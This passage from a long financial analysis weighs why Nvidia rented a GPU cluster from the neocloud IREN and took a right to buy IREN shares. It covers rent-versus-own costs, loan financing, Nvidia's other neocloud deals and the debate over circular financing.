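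How much less depends on how much of the right is counted as part of the contract. The GPUs for Nvidia's cluster will be Nvidia chips at an IREN site, so they should count toward vesting, though neither company has confirmed it. IREN's other air-cooled halls were to hold about 74,000 GPUs in 180 megawatts, and at that density Nvidia's 60 megawatts would hold nearly 25,000. If the right vests evenly as GPUs are installed, those GPUs would let Nvidia buy about 1.2 million shares, or 4 percent of the shares the right covers. On the Black–Scholes estimate for May, that part of the right was worth roughly $35 million to $45 million, about 1 percent of the contract's value. The whole right would have been worth a quarter to nearly a third of the contract's value, but most of that depends on GPUs that IREN has yet to install for other customers.

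Being IREN's customer therefore adds little to Nvidia's right to buy shares. If Nvidia left the cloud contract and IREN rented the same GPUs to someone else, they would still count toward that right under the published terms, because they would still be Nvidia GPUs at an IREN site.

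## The view that Nvidia is buying computing it needs

The cloud contract's stated purpose is internal AI and research work, which is also the reason Nvidia gives for renting much of its other cloud computing. Nvidia trains AI models and develops software for self-driving cars, which requires GPUs and data centers to house them. If this account is right, Nvidia would have wanted a cluster like the one at Childress even if renting it did nothing for chip sales.

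### What Nvidia uses the computing for

Nvidia's rented clouds support research on its open models and its software for autonomous vehicles, according to its quarterly report for July 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). The open models include Nemotron, a family of language models; Cosmos, for "physical AI" (robots and vehicles that have to deal with the physical world); and GR00T, for humanoid robots. Nvidia releases new versions often. In the July quarter alone, it launched Cosmos 3 and Alpamayo 2 Super, a reasoning model for robotaxis (NVIDIA, 2026).

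Nvidia probably earns little directly from its open Nemotron models, because anyone can download them. But according to NVIDIA's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the quarter to April, open-source AI could reduce demand for the company's products if developers ran it on competitors' platforms. Good open models that run well on Nvidia's chips help keep developers on its platform. Nvidia therefore trains Nemotron partly to sell chips, but the training still requires GPUs.

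Designing chips also takes a lot of computing. Engineers simulate a chip before manufacturing, then test it in complete systems, because some faults appear only when many GPUs work together. But Nvidia assigns this work to data centers it leases, not to rented clouds, so the cluster at Childress is more likely to train models than to test new chips.

Nvidia reports only a total for its rented computing, without a breakdown by model. It expects to pay $8 billion for cloud services in its fiscal 2028, which starts in February 2027. IREN's cluster costs $680 million a year for perhaps 25,000 GPUs. As a rough guide, $8 billion at the same price would rent about 290,000 GPUs, nearly four times as many as Microsoft is getting at Childress.

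Nvidia's research budget is large enough that it could plausibly use this much computing. The company spent $7.1 billion on research and development in the July quarter, 64 percent more than a year earlier. That is about $28 billion at an annual rate, and cloud payments of $8 billion would be a little over a quarter of it. Nvidia also named computing and infrastructure among the reasons its operating expenses rose in the April quarter. IREN's $680 million a year equals 2.4 percent of the research budget, so the contract is not too big for its stated purpose.

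### Nvidia's cloud commitments since mid-2025

Nvidia's commitments under multi-year cloud agreements rose from $12.6 billion in July 2025 to $26.0 billion in October. Nvidia said at the time that the agreements supported its research and DGX Cloud, a service it sold to other companies. By 26 April 2026 the commitments had reached $30 billion. Nvidia now described their purpose as "primarily" research and development and no longer mentioned DGX Cloud. It also noted that the capacity could shrink or end early.

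The total was $29 billion on 26 July. It falls as Nvidia makes each quarter's payments, so the small drop does not necessarily mean that Nvidia was renting less. Separately, Nvidia listed $36 billion of what it calls AI cloud agreements. Under these, a neocloud buys Nvidia's systems and Nvidia commits to renting computing from it. The neocloud may take the capacity back and sell it to someone else at a better price, which makes the commitment closer to a guarantee than to a purchase. The table shows when the payments fall due, in billions of dollars, along with those on data center leases that Nvidia has signed for its own use and that have not yet begun.

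| Nvidia's fiscal year | Cloud services, as of April | Cloud services, as of July | AI cloud agreements, as of July | Own leases not yet begun, as of July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2028 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| 2029 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| 2030 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| 2031 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 2032 and later | 2 | 1 | 9 | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 29 | 36 | 25 |

IREN announced the contract on 7 May, so the April total should not include it. If the contract is part of the $29 billion, it makes up about 12 percent of the computing that Nvidia rents for research. If it is one of the AI cloud agreements, Nvidia may have signed it mainly to give IREN a guaranteed customer, and the case that Nvidia needs the computing would be much weaker.

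The payment dates offer limited evidence. IREN's contract should add about $2.6 billion to Nvidia's payments in fiscal 2028 to 2031 and about $0.8 billion after that. Between April and July, the cloud service payments due in those four years rose from $22 billion to $25 billion, about as much as expected. But the payments due later fell from $2 billion to $1 billion, although IREN's contract by itself should have raised them. Nvidia rounds to the nearest billion and was probably changing other contracts too, so these figures can't settle the question. IREN's statement that the cluster is for Nvidia's internal work is better evidence, and it points to the research group.

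### DGX Cloud

Nvidia launched DGX Cloud in 2023 to sell computing under its own name. It rented clusters in cloud companies' data centers, added its own software and support, and sold access to businesses that wanted to train models. Nvidia was therefore competing for customers with the companies it rented from.

Nvidia's accounts suggest that it was selling less of this service by the middle of 2026. In April, Nvidia listed cloud services among the sources of its deferred revenue, which is money customers have paid for things it has yet to deliver. In July, it listed mainly hardware and software support, licenses and development work, and left out cloud services.

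Nvidia most likely pulled back because DGX Cloud competed with the companies that buy most of its chips. Hyperscalers alone brought Nvidia $37.9 billion in the April quarter, about half of its data center revenue. DGX Cloud was very unlikely to earn enough to justify giving them a reason to buy chips elsewhere. The AI cloud agreements avoid much of this conflict because the neocloud sells directly to outside customers, and Nvidia may receive a share of the revenue.

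The history of DGX Cloud weakens the claim that Nvidia's commitments reflect its researchers' needs. Some of the $26 billion in October 2025 commitments was probably for computing that Nvidia meant to resell. If it sold less than planned, Nvidia still had to pay for the computing, and the obvious use for the surplus was its own research. Part of the "research" computing of April 2026 may have been such surplus.

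The IREN contract is harder to explain as leftover capacity. By the time IREN announced it, Nvidia had stopped listing DGX Cloud as a purpose and already had $30 billion of cloud services on order. A company with GPUs to spare would not normally rent more for 2027 at roughly the market price. Either Nvidia's researchers needed the computing or Nvidia had another reason to want IREN as a supplier.

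### Why rent chips that Nvidia makes itself?

The obvious objection is that Nvidia could get GPUs at cost. It reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter to October 2026, which means a product it sells for $100 costs it about $25 to make. IREN buys the GPUs through Dell at full price and has to recover that money from Nvidia in rent. Nvidia therefore seems to be paying $100, plus IREN's profit, for what it could get for about $25.

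The usual answer is that GPUs are scarce. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in the company's November 2025 results that cloud GPUs were "sold out" (NVIDIA, 2025). Nvidia has since tried to secure more supply. It raised its commitments to suppliers from $119 billion to $279 billion in the July 2026 quarter, mostly to buy memory, according to finance chief Colette Kress, quoted in Jon Peddie Research's *nvidia financial results for q226 fy27* (2026). If Nvidia keeps a GPU that a customer would have bought for $100, it gives up $75 of profit on top of the $25 it spends making it, so the GPU costs Nvidia the full $100.

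This shows that Nvidia's own chips are not cheap for it to use in a shortage, but not that renting is better than owning. IREN has to buy the GPUs too, so other customers have one fewer to buy whether a GPU sits in Nvidia's hall or IREN's. When Nvidia rents, it receives the $100 once Dell buys the chip, then pays it back over five years as part of the rent. The price of the chip roughly cancels out, whatever the margin and however short the supply. The comparison therefore depends mainly on whether IREN charges more for the hall, power, staff and financing than Nvidia would spend on them itself.

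A rough comparison can be made using IREN's own figures. It uses the $1.6 billion that IREN is paying Dell for equipment and assumes running costs of 15 percent of revenue, as IREN expected with Microsoft. It also assumes that the hall has 40 megawatts of IT load and costs $15 million per megawatt, the middle of IREN's estimate for the Horizon halls. Nvidia's products are assumed to make up three-quarters of the Dell order, but the difference between the two totals would be the same for any share.

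| Cost to Nvidia over five years ($ billion) | Renting from IREN | Owning the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to IREN | 3.4 | 0 |
| Income from the Nvidia products in the cluster | −1.2 | 0 |
| Making those products | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Other equipment | 0 | 0.4 |
| Power, repairs and other running costs | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hall | 0 | 0.6 |
| Total | 2.5 | 1.8 |

On these assumptions, renting costs Nvidia about $0.7 billion more than owning, or a fifth of the rent. With running costs at 25 percent of revenue, the difference is only about $0.4 billion. The table understates the case for owning, because an owner would still have the hall and some old GPUs after five years, and an air-cooled hall should be cheaper to build than the liquid-cooled ones at Horizon.

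Owning would also be cheaper to finance. IREN pays 6 to 9 percent on its GPU loans and has to cover the interest from its customers' payments. Nvidia sold five-year bonds in June 2026 at an effective rate of 4.6 percent. It could also have paid for a cluster out of its cash flow. In the six months to July it spent $39 billion buying back its own shares, almost nine times what it spent on property, equipment and intangible assets.

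Renting therefore doesn't save Nvidia money. The better argument for renting is that it is faster. In both its annual report for the year to January and its April report, Nvidia described the supply of data centers, energy and capital as crucial and warned that expanding energy capacity takes years. It was writing about its customers and partners, but a site for its own researchers would face the same limits. IREN's existing halls make an early 2027 start possible, which Nvidia could hardly have matched by building a new site.

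An extra $0.7 billion is about what Nvidia earns in a day, based on its net income of $65.3 billion in the October quarter. That price is easy to justify if renting gives its researchers a cluster a year or two sooner. Renting for five years also means Nvidia won't have to find a use for an air-cooled hall in 2032, when its newest chips will probably need a quite different kind of facility.

### Nvidia's own data center leases

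However, Nvidia can get sites for itself. In July 2026 it had $25 billion of leases on data centers that it had not yet moved into, with terms of up to 20 years. It plans to use them mainly for engineering, product design and testing of its chips, networking products and systems. It has also committed $8 billion to capital spending, which includes data center equipment for its engineers. A data center tenant typically gets a building with power and brings its own machines and staff, so Nvidia is already doing for chip testing what critics say it should do for research.

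It makes sense for Nvidia to test unreleased chips in its own data centers and rent computing to train models. Engineers who test chips need to swap parts, change the cooling and keep their work secret from competitors, which would be awkward in another company's data center. Training a model like Nemotron requires a large, stable cluster of standard machines, which is what neoclouds sell. The air-cooled Blackwell GPUs at Childress will be well understood by 2027, so Nvidia has little reason to want them in its own data centers.

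Most of the leased sites also won't be ready soon enough to replace rented computing in the near term. Only $5 billion of the $25 billion in lease payments falls due before fiscal 2032, compared with $28 billion of the $29 billion for cloud services. Nvidia expects the leases to start at various dates up to fiscal 2033, and many of those dates depend on construction. Rented computing could meet Nvidia's needs until more of the sites are ready. IREN's contract would end in 2032, around the time the last leases begin. But Nvidia describes the leased sites as places for engineering and testing, so it would have to change its plans to train models there.

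The leases also give some reason for caution about how Nvidia describes the purpose of its commitments. In April it had $32.4 billion of leases still to begin, which it described as primarily for data centers to support its research and development. By July, the figure for its own use was $25 billion, and it listed another $20 billion of leases that it expected to reassign to third parties. Leases that began in between can explain only a small part of the drop, since the lease assets on Nvidia's balance sheet grew by just $1.1 billion. Nvidia may have moved some of the remaining leases into the group to be reassigned. If it did, then within three months of describing the space as mainly for research, it was planning to hand some of it over to others. It could do the same with rented GPUs if a contract allowed it.

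In remarks quoted by Jon Peddie Research, Kress also did not sharply separate research from growth. She described the cloud agreements and leases, together with the supplier contracts, as commitments "to capitalize on the substantial growth ahead of us". A company can need computing for research and also hope that renting it will help sales. Because both motives may apply, the research purpose does not reliably explain why Nvidia chose a particular supplier.

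### Why IREN, and why a right to buy shares?

A need for computing explains Nvidia's decision to rent better than its choice of IREN. At full rate, the contract will bring in five times as much each quarter as IREN's whole AI cloud business did just before the deal. IREN had not yet handed over any of the Microsoft halls or finished buying Mirantis. Nvidia already had deals with neoclouds that had longer records, such as CoreWeave and Lambda.

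There are good answers to this, but none makes IREN the obvious choice. More experienced providers may have had little capacity available for early 2027, since even Microsoft was short and renting from IREN. IREN already had power and data halls, and Nvidia's engineers know the equipment well enough to help if something goes wrong. A delay at Childress would be a nuisance for Nvidia's researchers, not a disaster, because most of their rented computing comes from other contracts.

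The share right is much harder to explain under this view. Microsoft's larger contract protects it against late delivery, as a company that needs computing on time would want. Nvidia may have asked for the same protection, but it also received the share right. Full vesting requires 600,000 GPUs, about 24 times as many as Nvidia is likely to be renting. IREN will install nearly all of them for other customers, so Nvidia won't be able to use them for Nemotron or its vehicle software.

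IREN was probably not the only company to give Nvidia such a right that quarter. In its July report, Nvidia disclosed new warrants, which are rights to buy a company's shares at a set price, covering $4.8 billion of stock in public companies. IREN's $2.1 billion would be less than half of that. In the previous fiscal year, some neoclouds had given Nvidia warrants in return for helping them build data centers by guaranteeing their leases. If Nvidia only wanted a cluster for its researchers, it would have no reason to ask for a right to buy shares that grows as other customers rent more GPUs.

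## The view that Nvidia is building up its own customers

Nvidia's right to buy IREN shares makes more sense if Nvidia wants IREN to become a large buyer of its chips. A contract from Nvidia could help IREN raise the money to buy them. On this view, Nvidia's researchers may well use the cluster at Childress, but Nvidia picked IREN and accepted the extra cost of renting because it wants more cloud providers to run on its chips.

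The possible sales are far larger than the rent. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Colette Kress put the company's revenue opportunity at about $40 billion per gigawatt with its newest systems, Vera Rubin, up from $25 billion with Blackwell. At that rate, filling the 5 gigawatts in the plan with IREN would bring Nvidia $130 billion to $200 billion, depending on whether Kress meant IT load or gross power. IREN has not ordered those systems and may never build all 5 gigawatts. But the contract would pay for itself if it led to about $0.9 billion of extra sales, less than 1 percent of the total, because the gross profit on them would cover the roughly $0.7 billion that Nvidia may lose by renting rather than owning.

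### Hyperscalers as customers and rivals

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta make up Nvidia's largest group of customers, and all four design their own AI chips. In *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) argues that a varied set of buyers is Nvidia's best defense against those chips. Tunguz reasons that hyperscalers have a lot to gain from workable chips of their own because Nvidia keeps about 75 percent of its revenue as gross profit, and that they can use those chips to bargain for lower prices even if they keep buying from Nvidia.

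A neocloud can't make that threat. It could buy from AMD, but it lacks the engineers and scale to design a chip, and many of its customers have written their software for Nvidia's. Kress made the same case to investors in August, describing a large market of customers "with no interest in designing their own custom silicon". She added that a country may give a regional cloud land and power that it would never give a foreign hyperscaler. Nvidia estimates that neoclouds will have 8 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2026, up from about 3 gigawatts a year earlier.

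Nvidia already depends less on hyperscalers than it did in late 2025. The table shows its data center revenue in billions of dollars. The figures for October 2025 and April 2026 are calculated from growth rates that Nvidia published later.

| Quarter to | Hyperscalers | Other data center customers | Others' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 35 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2026 | 43 | 32 | 43% |
| July 2026 | 49 | 40 | 45% |
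| October 2026 | 60 | 48 | 44% |

The April figures differ from those Nvidia first published, which showed an almost even split of $37.9 billion and $37.4 billion. Nvidia must have since moved customers with about $5 billion of quarterly purchases into the hyperscale group. Kress has forecast that the other customers will make up roughly half of the data center business, but they have not reached that share under the newer definition. The other customers also include manufacturers, banks and drug companies, so neoclouds make up only part of the 44 percent.

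Nvidia disclosed that three direct customers brought in 54 percent of its revenue in the April quarter. That figure can be a poor guide to its dependence on hyperscalers, because direct customers include server makers and distributors, which resell the chips. IREN, for example, buys Nvidia's chips through Dell.

Some evidence suggests that hyperscalers' own chips have begun to affect Nvidia's plans. In the summer of 2026, Jensen Huang told his finance team that big cloud companies planned to use other chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *'I don't even need you guys'* (Dina, 2026). This left Nvidia with more chip wafers and memory on order than it needed. Yet Amazon agreed in August to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028, and hyperscalers' purchases in the October quarter were 71 percent higher than a year before. Hyperscalers' chips are not yet shrinking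 Nvidia's sales, but they may well limit how fast those sales grow and what Nvidia can charge.

The main problem with the strategic view is that GPUs are scarce. In August Nvidia expected revenue to grow about 70 percent in its next fiscal year, although its customers' forecasts were high enough for revenue to double. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, helping IREN buy more only takes chips away from other customers. The help makes sense only if Nvidia is thinking about who will be buying in several years, when chips may be easier to get and hyperscalers' own designs will be better.

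Nvidia has good reason to think that far ahead. Its supply commitments reached $390 billion in October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That is more than three times its revenue for that quarter. Nvidia will need customers with finished data centers to take the chips made from those supplies, and a data center can take years to build. If Nvidia waited until chips were plentiful to help neoclouds grow, their data centers would be ready too late.

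Sales to neoclouds also include chips that hyperscalers end up using. Kress said sales to other customers grew partly because hyperscalers were renting extra capacity. Microsoft accounted for well over half of IREN's contracted ARR in May. If Microsoft switched to its own chips and stopped renting, IREN would lose its largest customer for Nvidia GPUs, so supporting IREN reduces Nvidia's dependence on Microsoft by less than the sales figures suggest. Nvidia does gain time, because Microsoft has committed to renting Nvidia GPUs from IREN for an average of five years, however good its own chips become.

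### How a customer's contract helps a neocloud borrow

Neoclouds may want to buy more GPUs than they can pay for. In its April report, Nvidia warned that companies with less capital may struggle to finance large projects, which could delay sales of its chips. IREN was losing money when it signed with Nvidia, and few would have lent it billions based on its own finances. A contract with a financially strong customer lets lenders rely on that customer's payments instead.

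The customer first commits to pay for a certain amount of computing over several years, which gives the lender a schedule of payments to lend against. According to Kress, lenders typically want one long-term commitment covering a data center's entire capacity. The lender then checks the customer's credit, because the customer's payments will repay the loan. A contract with Microsoft can therefore support a large loan even if the neocloud is losing money.

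The neocloud next pledges the GPUs and the contract payments to the lender. If the neocloud fails to repay, the lender can collect the payments or take the GPUs and sell them. The lender still has to trust the neocloud to deliver, since the customer will not keep paying without service. But a reliable payer and equipment it could sell reduce the lender's risk, so it can accept a lower interest rate.

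Microsoft's prepayments and the $3.6 billion loan together provide $5.5 billion for IREN's Microsoft GPUs, leaving IREN to cover only about $0.3 billion of their cost itself. At 6 percent, the loan costs $216 million in interest for the first full year. The prepayments carry no interest, so the average rate on the $5.5 billion is 3.9 percent. If IREN had borrowed the full amount at 9 percent, the rate on the Mackenzie loan, its interest for that year would have been about $500 million.

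The prepayment helps less from the third year, when Microsoft starts deducting it from its bills. The table below compares the cash IREN has each year to repay a loan under the Microsoft and Nvidia contracts, in billions of dollars. It assumes that IREN repays each loan in five equal annual payments, that direct costs take 15 percent of revenue, and that Microsoft spreads its deductions evenly over the last three years. For Nvidia, it assumes no prepayment and a loan for the full $1.6 billion cost of the equipment.

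| | Microsoft, years 1–2 | Microsoft, years 3–5 | Nvidia, every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's payments | 1.94 | 1.29 | 0.68 |
| Direct costs | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Cash left to repay the loan | 1.65 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Loan payment at 6 percent | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Cash divided by loan payment | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Lenders look closely at the ratio in the last row, because a ratio below 1 would mean the contract could not cover the loan. On these assumptions, Nvidia's contract could support a loan for all the GPUs, with more room for error than Microsoft's contract has in its later years. At 9 percent interest, the ratio for Nvidia's contract would still be 1.4.

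But IREN still did not have that loan in November, so it is too early to tell whether having Nvidia as a customer will get it terms like those on the Microsoft loan. If the rate fell from 9 to 6 percent as a result, IREN would save $48 million in the first year and about $160 million over five years. The five-year saving would be useful, but it is less than a tenth of the cost of the equipment.

The announcement may also have helped IREN sell its convertible notes a week later. Buyers of those notes were investing in IREN as a whole rather than in the cloud contract, and an association with Nvidia probably made the notes more attractive. The timing is the only evidence for this, though, and IREN had already sold such notes before the deal.

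### Nvidia's other deals with neoclouds

Nvidia has supported other neoclouds in several ways, and its deal with Lambda is the most similar to the one with IREN. Nvidia agreed to rent back 10,000 of its own GPUs from Lambda, according to Techstrong IT. The deal gave Lambda a strong customer and Nvidia computing for its own work. The IREN contract probably covers more than twice as many GPUs, which IREN had to order after signing, and it also includes software and staff. Daniel Roberts presented the contract as showing that IREN can offer more than bare metal, in a statement quoted in Edge Infrastructure Review's *IREN lands $3.4B NVIDIA AI cloud deal as neocloud battle intensifies*. Nvidia is a valuable reference for a company new to managed services, because few customers know better how a GPU cluster should run.

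Nvidia acts more like an insurer for CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds. CoreWeave disclosed in September 2025 that Nvidia had agreed, until April 2032, to buy capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to other customers, under an order with an initial value of $6.3 billion. By contrast, Nvidia is renting IREN's cluster for its own researchers. Nvidia also owns a stake in CoreWeave, worth $3.3 billion in November 2025 according to Fortune (2025), so it benefits directly when CoreWeave does well.

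Nvidia has supported Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, by joining other investors in a $700 million purchase of its shares in December 2024. A share sale gives a neocloud cash it can spend at once and never has to repay. IREN has received no such cash from Nvidia. Nebius also gets some new Nvidia products early. On the August call, Kress named it as the first customer for the Groq 3 LPX, a system that runs trained models at high speed.

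Some neoclouds rent their buildings, and landlords may doubt that a young company can keep paying for years. Nvidia therefore guaranteed some partners' leases in exchange for warrants. If those partners defaulted, Nvidia could owe up to $3.5 billion, an amount that falls as they pay their rent over five to seven years. The partners have set aside $712 million with a third party to cover possible losses, about a fifth of the total. A lease guarantee would do little for IREN, which owns its data centers. IREN gave Nvidia a right much like those warrants but received no guarantee in return. Nvidia has since used guarantees on a much larger scale for AI developers, including one of up to $105 billion for an OpenAI site in Ohio.

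Under Nvidia's newest approach, the AI cloud agreement, it guarantees part of a neocloud's revenue and also takes a share of anything earned above that amount. Suppose a data center could bring in $1 billion a year, and Nvidia guaranteed $400 million in return for 10 percent of any revenue above $400 million. If customers paid $900 million, Nvidia would receive $50 million. If they paid only $250 million, Nvidia would have to pay the missing $150 million. The guarantee lets the neocloud borrow without first renting its whole data center to a single customer, so it can take on many smaller ones.

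Kress described this as getting "paid twice", first for the chips and then from the rent. In remarks quoted by Jon Peddie Research, she said Nvidia receives its share only if the neocloud meets certain criteria. Commitments under these agreements fell from $36 billion in July to $32 billion in October. The commitments take effect only after the neocloud has found outside financing, according to *英伟达：与新云协议相关的承诺总额为320亿美元*, a DoNews item on Kress's November call.

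IREN has announced no such revenue share, and Nvidia introduced the program in July, two months after its deal with IREN. But the share right could similarly let Nvidia profit from IREN's success with other customers, without Nvidia having promised to cover a shortfall.

### Customer referrals and Nvidia's pullback

Nvidia also helps IREN with sales. Roberts said in May that Nvidia's referrals made a sales team unnecessary, and Kress similarly described in August how Nvidia connects neoclouds with demand from developers who use its software. At the end of September, IREN had about $7.3 billion of backlog from customers other than Microsoft and Nvidia. It had signed most of that since May, when its only large block of GPUs contracted to such customers, at Prince George, was worth $0.5 billion a year. Nvidia's referrals may have brought in some of this business, but customers were looking for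 GPUs everywhere, and IREN would probably have found many of these customers by itself.

Nvidia is now less likely to provide the "other support mechanisms" that Roberts mentioned in May. Dina reported that Huang and Kress began to question the return on some of Nvidia's deals about a month after it announced its financing program in July, and that the company had paused several by the end of August. In October Huang met neocloud executives in Berlin and told them to get their customers to pay in advance. People who heard or knew of the remarks said Huang told the executives "I don't even need you guys" and threatened to give all the capacity to Elon Musk.

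Nvidia announced Huang's resignation on 12 November, leaving the decision to Kress as interim chief executive. In *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, Kerravala (2026) expected Nvidia to carry on much as before in the short term. For neoclouds, this meant continuing the pullback. Kress told investors that Nvidia would be "disciplined & selective" (quoted by Tunguz) and that neoclouds should bring their own capital and powered buildings.

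IREN meets only part of that test. It has sites and grid connections, and its newest customer on a five-year contract agreed to prepay most of the cost of its GPUs, as Huang had advised. But in November IREN still had to find about $6 billion for its building plans. The change of policy should not affect the cloud contract, because Nvidia has already signed it. Any further help from Nvidia would have to pass Kress's stricter test.

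Tunguz thinks the pullback is a mistake, and points out that the share of Nvidia's data center revenue from customers other than hyperscalers fell in the same quarter. It fell by only about one percentage point, and a more likely cause than the pullback is that hyperscalers bought more because they could get Vera Rubin systems running faster. That took them about a month, half the time they had needed for the previous generation, according to Kerravala. Sales to other customers still rose 18 percent in three months. A neocloud that lost Nvidia's support in August would also have had GPUs already on order, so the effect on sales should come later.

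The pullback suggests that Nvidia always meant to limit the risk it took to support neoclouds. In May it could help IREN at little risk by renting computing that its own researchers could use. Huang and Kress came to doubt its guarantees for other companies, which carried more risk.

### Favoritism and competition

Critics of such deals worry that Nvidia will favor the cloud providers it has a stake in, or use its money to keep rival chip makers out. France's competition authority raised a related concern in a June 2024 opinion on generative AI and mentioned Nvidia's investments in cloud providers such as CoreWeave. The opinion warned about the market but did not find that Nvidia had broken the law. In its April 2026 report, Nvidia mentioned regulatory inquiries and investigations in general terms and expected no material harm from them.

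Nvidia responds that it owns no cloud and is "a neutral partner to every sovereign and neocloud". Its strategy depends on having many buyers, so it has a strong interest in keeping many clouds in business. But it also owns shares in some neoclouds and has rights to buy shares in others, so it gains more when those companies grow than when others do. In a shortage it can decide which customers get chips first, and Huang's threat in Berlin shows that neoclouds cannot be sure of their supply.

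According to secwatch.observer, Nvidia was shipping Vera Rubin systems to five cloud companies by November 2026: Google, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius. CoreWeave and Nebius have both sold shares to Nvidia, but this is weak evidence of favoritism because they are also among the largest and most experienced neoclouds. IREN had expected its first Vera Rubin chips at the end of 2026 but was not among the five, so the share right had not made it one of the first to receive them.

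The share right gives IREN a slight reason to buy some of its chips from AMD, because each Nvidia GPU that IREN installs lets Nvidia gain more at the expense of IREN's other shareholders. The right would therefore be a strange way to keep AMD out of IREN's data centers, though it does give Nvidia a reason to favor IREN.

Nvidia's data center designs and referrals are more likely to have that effect. If IREN builds its halls around Nvidia's systems and Nvidia sends it customers who want Nvidia GPUs, IREN would have to change the halls and find different customers to switch to AMD. None of the terms published in May prevents IREN from switching, whereas the guaranteed site in Ohio must use Nvidia equipment almost exclusively. The cloud contract is also too small to close off much of the market, since its 60 megawatts are less than 1 percent of the capacity Nvidia expects neoclouds to have by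 the end of the year.

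## The view that the money goes in a circle

Critics say Nvidia's help for neoclouds is a reason to distrust its sales figures. They argue that if Nvidia provides part of the money that customers spend on its chips, its revenue overstates everyone else's demand for computing. Some call this vendor financing, others circular financing, and a few allege accounting fraud. These are different charges, so evidence for one may not support another.

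### Vendor financing, circular financing and round-tripping

Vendor financing is a loan, investment or guarantee that a seller provides to help customers buy its products. Suppose a cloud company buys GPUs for $100 million. It pays $20 million itself and borrows $80 million from a bank, and the chip maker guarantees the loan. The chip maker receives $100 million and pays out nothing. But if the cloud company fails before repaying any of the loan, and the bank can sell the GPUs for only $30 million, the chip maker owes the bank $50 million. Car makers take a similar risk when they lend to their customers.

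In circular financing, a supplier gives money to a customer, which uses it to buy the supplier's products. Suppose a chip maker buys $80 million of new shares in a cloud company, which adds $20 million of its own and spends the total on the chip maker's GPUs. The chip maker reports $100 million of revenue, but its cash rises by only $20 million before the cost of making the GPUs. At Nvidia's profit margin, that cost is about $25 million, so the chip maker ends up with about $5 million less cash than it started with, and owns shares that may turn out to be worth far more than $80 million, or nothing.

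The bank loan is financing but is not circular, because the bank's money paid for the GPUs. Money can also go in a circle without any financing, when a supplier buys something at a fair price from one of its own customers. For example, a truck maker does this routinely if it sells trucks to the haulage company that moves its parts.

Round-tripping means paired transactions with no real business purpose, made to inflate reported revenue. Suppose the chip maker pays $100 million for computing it will never use, and the cloud company pays $100 million for GPUs it never unpacks. Both report $100 million of revenue, but neither has gained cash. A useful test is whether each company would still want its half of the deal if the other half were cancelled. The truck maker and the haulage company pass this test, because the truck maker would still need to move its parts and the haulage company would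 still need trucks.

| Example | Chip maker's revenue | Its cash from the deal, before the cost of the GPUs | Why the customer buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor financing, by guarantee | $100 million | $100 million, less anything it owes the bank later | To use the GPUs |
| Circular financing, by buying shares | $100 million | $20 million, plus the shares | To use the GPUs |
| Round-tripping | $100 million | None | To inflate revenue |

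Only round-tripping is deceptive by definition, because its purpose is to mislead people who read the accounts. Vendor financing and circular financing are deceptive only if a company hides or misreports the terms. Even when fully disclosed, these arrangements can be unwise, because the company may lose money on the loans it makes to its customers.

### The critics' argument

The full argument against Nvidia has five steps:

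1. Nvidia puts money into its customers.
2. The customers spend it on Nvidia's chips.
3. Investors and lenders treat those sales as independent demand.
4. Share prices and loans depend on that belief.
5. If demand disappoints, the losses will therefore spread well beyond Nvidia.

Few critics make the whole argument. Investors and newsletter writers mostly argue that Nvidia is funding its own sales, while central banks worry more about debt and how losses would spread.

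There is little doubt that Nvidia supports its customers financially. *Circular Financing* (Tunguz, 2025) recounts that in September 2025 Nvidia announced a commitment to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which analysts immediately compared with the telecom bubble of the 1990s. By October 2026 Nvidia had put more than $170 billion at risk for neoclouds, according to reporting by The Information summarized in *Huang: neocloud demand is 'off the charts'* (Dina, 2026). Much of that is probably promises rather than cash, since Nvidia's support for neoclouds relies heavily on guarantees and long-term commitments.

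The claim that customers spend the money on Nvidia's chips is almost as easy to accept, because GPUs are a neocloud's largest expense. Ed Zitron, a writer known for attacking the AI industry's finances, makes the point satirically in *The Hater's Guide To Circular Financing (Part One)* (2026), which imagines Jensen Huang telling a rally that AI labs want his GPUs but are losing too much money to afford them.

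The US Federal Reserve describes a less visible kind of support in its Financial Stability Report of November 2026. According to *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the report, GPU makers often guarantee the resale value of GPUs that customers have pledged to lenders. If a GPU maker guarantees that a batch will be worth $30 million when the loan ends, and the batch sells for $10 million, the GPU maker pays the $20 million difference. GPU makers and hyperscalers often buy shares in the borrowers as well, and the Fed calls the resulting pattern circular financing. It warns that a downturn could hurt these companies much more than the debts on their balance sheets suggest.

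It is harder to show that investors mistake these sales for independent demand. Suppose a supplier's revenue rises from $100 million to $150 million, and customers paid for $30 million of the new sales with money from the supplier. Independent demand grew by 50 percent if they would have bought the same products without that money, and by 20 percent if they would have bought none of them. Nobody can tell from the accounts which is right, because nobody records what customers would have done without the money.

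Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank, wrote in the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that "circular financing is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". The review calls AI financing opaque because the companies own stakes in one another and have promised to buy from and finance one another. This criticism is about missing information, and demand may still be strong even if it is hard to measure.

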